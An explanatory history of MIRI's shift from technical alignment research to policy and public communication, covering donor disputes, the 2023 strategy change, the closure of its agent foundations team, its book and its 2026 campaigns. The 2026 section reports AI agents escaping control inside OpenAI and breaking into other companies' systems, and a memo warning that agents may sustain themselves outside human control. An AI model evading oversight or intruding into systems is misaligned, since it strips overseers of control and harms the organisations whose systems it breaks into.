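- Garrabrant's agent foundations research continued, with retreats and with workshops held jointly with the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation.
- The Visible Thoughts Project had produced two complete runs of 1,000 steps each, and more were under way.
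- MIRI was paying for at least part of the work of Vivek Hebbar's new team.

The list shows that research had not stopped, but it is modest. Three people is far fewer than the research team of 20 that MIRI had expected to have in 2020. Even the person who listed the Visible Thoughts Project admitted that it was not "a stunning exemplar of efficient success".

One commenter asked whether scaling back was wise even if MIRI had no good plan. If somebody stumbled on the crucial insight, MIRI would have to turn it quickly into mathematics, then a design, then code, and an organisation can lose the skill to do this when its people leave. The commenter suggested that MIRI do some technical research just to stay in practice, and there were plenty of unsolved problems in decision theory to work on. Sabien answered that both teams had been working all along. This is a good answer for the mathematics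 but less convincing for the code, because most of MIRI's engineers had left by the end of 2021.

Another suggestion was that MIRI should do busywork to show that it wasn't lazy. The MIRI voice called this silly, saying that MIRI had plenty of small things worth doing but no strategy with more than a tiny chance of saving the world.

The evidence supports Sabien's version. MIRI was still trying to reduce the danger and still funding technical research, but its two most influential thinkers had stopped doing such research as their main work. "Temporarily" may have been too generous, though. According to a note to the 2024 strategy update, both thought that people are not yet intelligent enough to be working on technical alignment. They wanted humanity to find ways of making people smarter first, and then to leave the problem to those smarter people. That view is more pessimistic than simply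 not having found a promising agenda, although others at MIRI were more hopeful.

### Did donors learn of the pessimism too late?

Some donors felt cheated. A LessWrong user called iceman, who had apparently given more than $100,000, wrote that Yudkowsky had no workable plan and had decided to "live off our donations, running out the clock". Another commenter complained more mildly that Yudkowsky had realised in 2015, by his own account on Bankless, that he had no workable plan, but had not shared this until "Death with Dignity" in 2022. A third denied that Yudkowsky had said this on Bankless, and added that he had never claimed to have a workable plan.

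The complaint is wrong about 2022, because MIRI's leaders had already made their pessimism public in the December 2020 update, five months before MIRI announced the two large cryptocurrency gifts. Yudkowsky's description of the situation as "incredibly grim" was public by November 2021. According to Bensinger, the *Financial Times* had reported in 2014 that Soares saw only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI.

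People who gave between 2017 and 2019 have a better case. In December 2019 Soares was still predicting exciting results before long, but a year later he wrote off the programme. Nothing suggests he had been hiding what he knew, but MIRI's secrecy meant donors had to take his word for how the work was going.

Donors still cannot tell how much of the about $19.6 million MIRI spent from 2017 to 2020 went into the programme that failed, because they have never had a full account of MIRI's undisclosed projects. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, somebody asked for an account of these projects, with their costs and the hours spent on them, leaving out anything too dangerous to describe. A MIRI employee replied that people overestimate how much MIRI withheld for fear of speeding up AI, and that this fear was not why it did not publish exhaustive lists of its outputs and budget. If so, safety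 does not explain the lack of a full account.

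## Why did MIRI turn to policy and public communication in 2023, and what followed?

MIRI turned to policy and public communication because its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public reaction to AI in early 2023 gave them a little hope that governments might stop the race. MIRI wrote in its 2024 strategy update that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. It has since parted with its agent foundations team, promoted a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and campaigned for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI, which governments had not agreed to by December 2026.

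### The argument for changing course

MIRI had long put much more hope in technical alignment research than in an international halt, even though the research had made little progress. A halt seemed obviously difficult to MIRI because governments would have to forbid large training runs everywhere and enforce the ban against states and companies with strong reasons to cheat. By the end of 2023, MIRI had become less hopeful about research and more hopeful about governments, and it considered a halt the more promising option.

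The argument is that MIRI should work for a halt, even though it would probably fail, because research is even less likely to prevent extinction. For illustration, a halt might have a 2% chance and research 1%. MIRI had become more pessimistic about alignment research succeeding unless policy gave researchers more time, so a halt would also improve the research's chances.

An organisation choosing between plans should consider how much its own work would add to each plan's chances, not only how good those chances are. It may have little to contribute to a plan with better chances. MIRI had worked on alignment for about twenty years and had little experience of policy. The most serious objection from inside MIRI started from this point.

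### The evidence MIRI cited

MIRI gave one reason for greater pessimism and several for greater hope. It was more pessimistic because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected. The models made it more plausible to those staff that developers could reach world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithmic ideas.

The hopeful evidence was how people reacted. They responded better than MIRI had expected to Yudkowsky's Bankless interview in February 2023 and to his March article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. The article was the magazine's most viewed page for a week. It also prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing, according to Stewart (2024) in *April 2024 Newsletter*. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio then spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI,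 DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In December 2023 Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited to a US Senate forum on AI risk. Majority leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking each of them for their "p(doom)", their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI said that at the start of the year it would not have predicted this level of interest. MIRI had already announced in October that technical research was no longer its top priority, so the forum cannot have caused the change of strategy.

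MIRI began to speak out before it had much hope of being heard, and optimism about policy came later. In the comments on the October announcement, a MIRI employee recalled that by late December 2022 MIRI had joined the calls to stop building towards AGI, mostly "on general principle, for lack of any better ideas". Yudkowsky told Bankless that he had time for podcasts because he was on sabbatical, so that interview was hardly part of a communications plan either.

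Gretta Duleba, whom MIRI hired in 2023 to manage communications, explained in the same comments why the reaction was such a surprise. For a long time the prevailing view at MIRI was that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite people into building it faster. MIRI was also used to its arguments failing with people in the technology industry, and had wrongly assumed that everyone else would respond the same way. By 2023 many at MIRI thought so much money and attention was going into AI that silence no longer helped, and Duleba wrote of the general public, "I think it's time to freak them out."

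This evidence suggests that people would listen. It is much weaker evidence that governments would act, since an article can be widely read even if few readers agree with it. Duleba also conceded one mistake. Critics had seized on Yudkowsky's line that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Duleba, who had helped edit the draft before she joined MIRI, said they would probably have made the meaning clearer if they had foreseen the reaction.

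### Three objectives, and how much time was left

MIRI set itself three objectives:

- **Policy:** make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands such systems far better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands.
- **Communications:** explain MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience, mainly to support the policy objective.
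- **Research:** continue a range of projects, including alignment research and work that supports the other two objectives.

If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI did not want the halt to be permanent, and said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. But regulators may find it hard to tell when it is safe to resume. Partly because of this, Soares proposed the alternative of making people smarter first, for example by emulating human brains on computers. He thought this was much less risky and that success would be easier to recognise.

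The plan also depends on how soon AGI arrives. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on this, using a definition of AGI from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one answer of 52 years. In 2017 MIRI's senior staff had thought it fairly likely that AGI would not exist by 2035. In *The Problem*, the later briefing, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

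### New leadership

Bourgon also replaced Soares as head of MIRI in 2023. They tried out the arrangement from February, made it official in June, and announced it in October. Soares became president and stayed on the board. He called the change largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", because Bourgon had run the organisation day to day for years, but he also thought Bourgon was better placed to use the new political openings. The trial began before the *TIME* article appeared, so the public's response to the article cannot have prompted it.

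MIRI hired two senior managers, one for each side of its work. Lisa Thiergart, a computer scientist who had worked in machine-learning laboratories and spent eight months on alignment research, took charge of research. Duleba had managed software teams at Google and then worked as a relationship counsellor. The board also gave Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon each a research budget, in addition to the research MIRI funded as an organisation, because they disagreed about which technical work was most promising.

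### Objections to the new strategy

Thiergart, the new head of research, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for effective regulation, but thought research was its greater comparative advantage in the medium and long term. She wanted more staff for experimental work, and she wanted research on questions that regulators could not yet answer, such as how to measure whether a system is safe. She thought technical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also thought it more promising to persuade the companies and build a scientific consensus than to hope for substantial regulation within one to three years.

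MIRI soon adopted part of her programme, though it did not reverse its priorities. In early 2024 it started a technical governance team to study the technical side of regulation. At first the team was only Thiergart and Peter Barnett.

The commenter who had counted only ten to twenty original attempts at alignment thought that researchers might solve it within ten years, about the same period as the median in MIRI's poll. Conceptual progress is often invisible to outsiders until someone publishes a result that others can follow. The commenter wanted more of the field's money and people to go to researchers with their own approaches, but did not oppose policy work. A MIRI employee sympathized with most of this.

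The researcher Wei Dai worried that if MIRI told everyone alignment was extremely hard, and the field then appeared to make progress, people would stop believing MIRI about anything else. This could happen even if the progress was illusory, because most people could not tell the difference. Dai had argued in 2011 that MIRI was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and now thought it was probably overconfident in the opposite direction. He still supported a pause. He put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about one half, and thought disaster about as likely even if alignment succeeded, for example because people might misuse the power that aligned AI gave them.

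MIRI's employee replied that the organisation should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. The employee said that the difficulty of alignment was also the real reason for wanting a halt, and that without it they would have been much less keen on government intervention. They argued that emphasising human misuse instead could encourage governments to race, since each would want the technology in the right hands first. They added that policymakers did not have to judge exactly how hard alignment was, because they could see that nobody had solved it, that experts disagreed about how to solve it, and that many leaders in the field saw a serious chance of failing.

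This is a good answer to the charge of exaggeration, but it doesn't resolve Dai's harder case, in which outsiders mistake false progress for real progress and MIRI loses their trust even though it was right.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were divided about whether MIRI could do policy and communication work. One praised the change but noted that MIRI had chosen its staff for technical knowledge and might now need different skills. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical research. On LessWrong, a reader who had also found MIRI's retreat from alignment demoralising replied that people should do what they think works, not keep up a doomed effort in order to encourage others.

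### The end of the agent foundations team

In its January update, MIRI wrote that it was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team. Six months later it parted with the group that had done its best-known mathematics. MIRI explained in its June 2024 newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such work yielding significant results in time. The leadership considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that raised its own money while MIRI handled the administration, but rejected both options. Scott Garrabrant and the others would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers.

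Abram Demski, a member of the team, described the decision more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, writing that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Taking part in the decision and later applying for grants and jobs had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had not yet found funding and was asking readers to support him directly.

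In the comments on the newsletter from MIRI (2024), one reader asked why an organisation that wanted to buy time would stop supporting research that could use it. Another put the point almost as a formula, in which the thing to maximise is a product:

value of a delay = length of the delay × rate of progress on alignment

If researchers make no progress during the extra year, the year is worth nothing. The formula is the strongest argument against MIRI if the halt is short. If the halt is indefinite, society could rebuild the research later. The commenter accepted that working only for a pause would then make sense, but saw no clear way to achieve an indefinite halt. MIRI replied more narrowly that it still sponsored some alignment research and was glad that agent foundations existed, but that its leaders collectively did not have enough hope in that particular work to keep funding it.

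One person who had drafted an open letter against the closure decided, after talking to the team, that working separately would be healthier for them than staying with an employer that did not believe in the work. AFFINE, the network proposed as the team's new home, later obtained only relatively small amounts of money. The closure therefore hurt the research, even if the team had good reasons to want independence.

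### The governance team and the book

The technical governance team works on how a halt could operate. Governments would need to locate advanced AI chips, check that nobody is using them for large training runs, and test what existing models can do. The team has studied methods for all three. In *Import AI 421*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew attention to a paper by MIRI researchers on the technical tools needed to slow or stop AI progress. In late 2025 the team published a draft international agreement. The team also compared four ways the world might govern AI and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

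The communications team concentrated on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. The title states their conclusion about any superintelligence built with anything like present methods. The book reached number 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and its endorsers ranged from Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon. Reviewers often disagreed sharply. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book earned. In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI wrote that several members of Congress had told it the book had influenced their thinking, but that it remained to be seen how much action would follow.

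MIRI aimed to raise $6 million, including a matching grant of $1.6 million, but received just over $1.8 million from donors. That was enough to claim the whole grant, for a total of about $3.4 million. Together with the $10 million it expected to have in reserve, this could pay for about 20 months at its projected 2026 budget of $8 million, instead of the two years it wanted. The budget reflected the change in its priorities, with $3.2 million planned for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which included most of its governance work. MIRI still did a small amount of alignment research of its own.

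### MIRI in 2026

MIRI expanded its public work. MIRI (2026) reported in March that its communications team had grown from 5 people to 13. The same newsletter described a briefing that Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers had given Senator Bernie Sanders. MIRI then launched AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction. It hopes that readers who come for the other subjects will also consider its main argument. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) also mentions new donations, six governance papers, and an article in *The Hill* that called on the United States to lead a global halt.

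By autumn MIRI could point to actual incidents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) described how AI agents had escaped control inside OpenAI in May and begun breaking into other companies' systems in July. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents. But OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

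MIRI responded with a statement and a memo. Aaron Scher of the governance team wrote the statement, and Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed it. The memo warns that AI agents will probably soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control. It addresses the suggestion that people could simply unplug a rogue system, which Duleba had listed in 2023 among the questions reporters asked most often.

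In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, with plans for cinemas and for outdoor advertisements in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) thought the campaign's film would persuade few newcomers because it appeals to the fear of extinction, which most viewers already agree is bad, without defining superintelligence or explaining why it would kill anyone. Another user replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI could kill everyone.

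### How far governments have moved

Governments now discuss the danger openly but have not agreed to a halt. At the end of April 2026 Sanders brought together American and Chinese researchers to call for international cooperation, and said that Congress had not seriously discussed the existential threat. Around the same time the White House began considering an executive order on oversight of the most advanced models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. In September world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks, welcomed this but wrote that the situation urgently needed practical solutions (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). A day earlier, Miotti had urged governments to act without waiting for another warning (Miotti 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent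 AI While We Still Can*).

MIRI's clearest documented influence is on one member of Congress. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book at a hearing in January 2026, and in late February he cited it when he announced that he was pushing legislation to keep AI controllable. MIRI called the bill a positive sign, but it is domestic, and MIRI believes only international coordination will be enough.
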